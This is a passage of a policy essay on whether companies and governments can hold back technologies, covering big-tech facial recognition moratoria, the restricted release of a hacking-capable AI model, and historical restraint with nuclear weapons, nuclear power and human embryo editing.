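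In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition within days of each other. They made different promises and have kept them to different degrees.

IBM went furthest, telling Congress that it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition. However, Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office in 2023 for a system that would let police and immigration officials compare a person's photograph with a database. In September 2020, IBM had called this kind of matching the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM denied breaking its promise, saying the system was not for mass surveillance and could not accept video, which software normally needs to identify faces in a crowd.

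Searching a database of photographs for one suspect is less intrusive than scanning everyone in a street with live video. But the promise allowed IBM to decide what "general purpose" meant after a customer had offered it money. Although IBM had announced its withdrawal from the market, under the contract it also replaced Fujitsu as supplier and took over the platform Fujitsu had built, according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023).

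Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of the facial recognition in Rekognition, its image-analysis software. It extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021 without explaining why, Computer Weekly reports. In 2023 Amazon told Wilding that police departments still could not use the software to compare faces in criminal investigations. The Justice Department later disclosed that the FBI was beginning to use Rekognition, which raised the question of whether the restriction covered federal agencies. Neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI's use included facial recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. A former employee has accused Amazon of selling the technology to British police, which the company denies, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use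 of Rekognition*.

*Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) reported that Microsoft's promise would last until the United States had a national law "grounded in human rights". The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct still barred customers from using its AI services for facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. It also barred police anywhere in the world from using them to identify people in real time with body-worn or dashboard cameras. It did not impose the same blanket ban on federal agencies or on foreign police who search stored photographs.

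The same code prohibits customers from trying to infer people's emotions from their faces, movements or voices. If our vendor had built its emotion scores on Microsoft's services, it would have had to find another supplier, even in countries where the scores are legal.

The three companies' decisions had some effect on what police could buy, but it is difficult to say how much they reduced police use of facial recognition, because police could still turn to specialists such as Clearview AI. Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in 2020, during an investigation by privacy regulators, so a government could also restrict a supplier that the large companies' decisions had not. These cases are reasonable evidence that a company can refuse a profitable market for years, but they only weakly support the claim that its refusal keeps a technology out of that market.

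### Restricted and delayed releases

Companies can also limit who gets a system. In 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, available to selected organisations instead of the public. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

Whether this counts as non-deployment depends on the harm in question. Criminals could not simply buy access to the model, so Anthropic had not released it to them. The selected organisations could use it, so any harm they did with it would come from deployment. A thief could also try to steal the model, because Anthropic had trained it and was running it. Someone who believed that nobody should build such a model would not regard the restriction as a refusal.

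Access restrictions vary in strictness. Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to some facial recognition features, and gave existing customers a year to get approval. This can keep out careless or abusive customers, but approved customers still get the technology. Counting every approval scheme as non-deployment would make refusals look more common than they are.

A delay counts as non-deployment while it lasts. Suppose a model would do 100 units of harm a year. Delaying its release by six months averts 50 units. If software makers fix enough flaws in those months to reduce later harm by a fifth, the delay also averts 20 units a year after release. The delay postpones the model's benefits too, so it is worthwhile only if the harm averted is greater than the benefits lost.

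Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people overlook this because they treat any pressure as irresistible, so holding AI back seems worthless unless it can be held back forever. Grace distinguishes slowing AI in general from moving effort into safer kinds of research and from halting one kind of work until there is good reason to think it safe. A company that cannot slow the whole field might still be able to do either of the other two.

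Rivals limit how much time a company can gain by restricting access to a system. By October 2026, the public was using OpenAI's Astra, which may have hacking abilities similar to those of the system Anthropic restricted. Anthropic's restriction therefore probably delayed public access to such abilities by months rather than years. But by that October, the organisations with early access had been able to fix some of their software.

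### Technologies that people held back

Few people have tried to prevent an AI capability everywhere, so the best evidence comes from other technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists weapons and civilian projects that governments abandoned even though many people at the time thought they were inevitable. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons designed to spread "death dust", and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has since collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need proper analysis.

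Such lists can understate or overstate restraint. People remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that were planned but never built, so restraint may be more common than it looks. But a researcher looking for restraint may also see it where a technology wasn't good enough. Maas partly attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries alone might explain much of it.

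AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* applies a stricter test to some of its cases. The test requires that someone had a strong incentive to pursue the technology but held back because of concerns such as ethics or risks to distant people, rather than an immediate downside to themselves. Three technologies that nearly meet this test resemble AI in different ways.

**Nuclear weapons.** States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and according to Maas abandoned most of them. They did so even though a bomb offers a great military advantage and a state that gives one up may have armed neighbours. Like nuclear weapons, the most advanced AI has military value and requires large, expensive facilities that governments could inspect. But a bomb programme takes years and earns no revenue, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they build the next.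 A thief can also copy a model far more easily than steal a stockpile of enriched uranium. And restraint limited the number of states with nuclear weapons but did not stop some states from building them.

Nuclear power offered commercial as well as strategic benefits. Italy banned it, while France built many plants. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety rules made plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Because companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so limits on deployment also slowed development. The same could happen to AI products that improve through use, though a company can also improve a model privately.

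A comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that governments would find it harder to build support for strict rules on AI than on nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later. The benefits of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, are also spread across the public, and nobody can charge for most of them. AI Impacts considers current nuclear safety rules badly mistaken and estimates that countries' restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes caused thousands of deaths a year. If so, the nuclear case is evidence that societies can refuse a valuable technology and that they can be wrong to do so.

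Grace points out that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. The knowledge is public, which William Dally told senators is also true of AI algorithms, and the equipment is fairly cheap. A scientist in China did edit the genes of human embryos that became babies, but the authorities imprisoned him and no industry followed.

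Unlike AI, embryo editing would take decades to bring parents and governments most of its benefits, and many people find the idea repugnant. Scientists also objected to it before there was an industry to defend it, whereas many researchers have already built careers on AI and companies depend on it. For similar reasons, AI Impacts doubts that a taboo among researchers could hold back AI as one did geoengineering. Maas likewise thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, including a long development period with no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and strong public aversion.

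*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that there is a strong case for at least creating the option to hold back advanced AI, but that it is much less clear which forms of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice. The answer may depend partly on how narrowly people define what they want to stop. Doctors now edit the blood cells of patients with sickle cell disease, while most countries with rules on the subject forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The two practices use much of the same science, and allowing the first has not forced anyone to allow the second.
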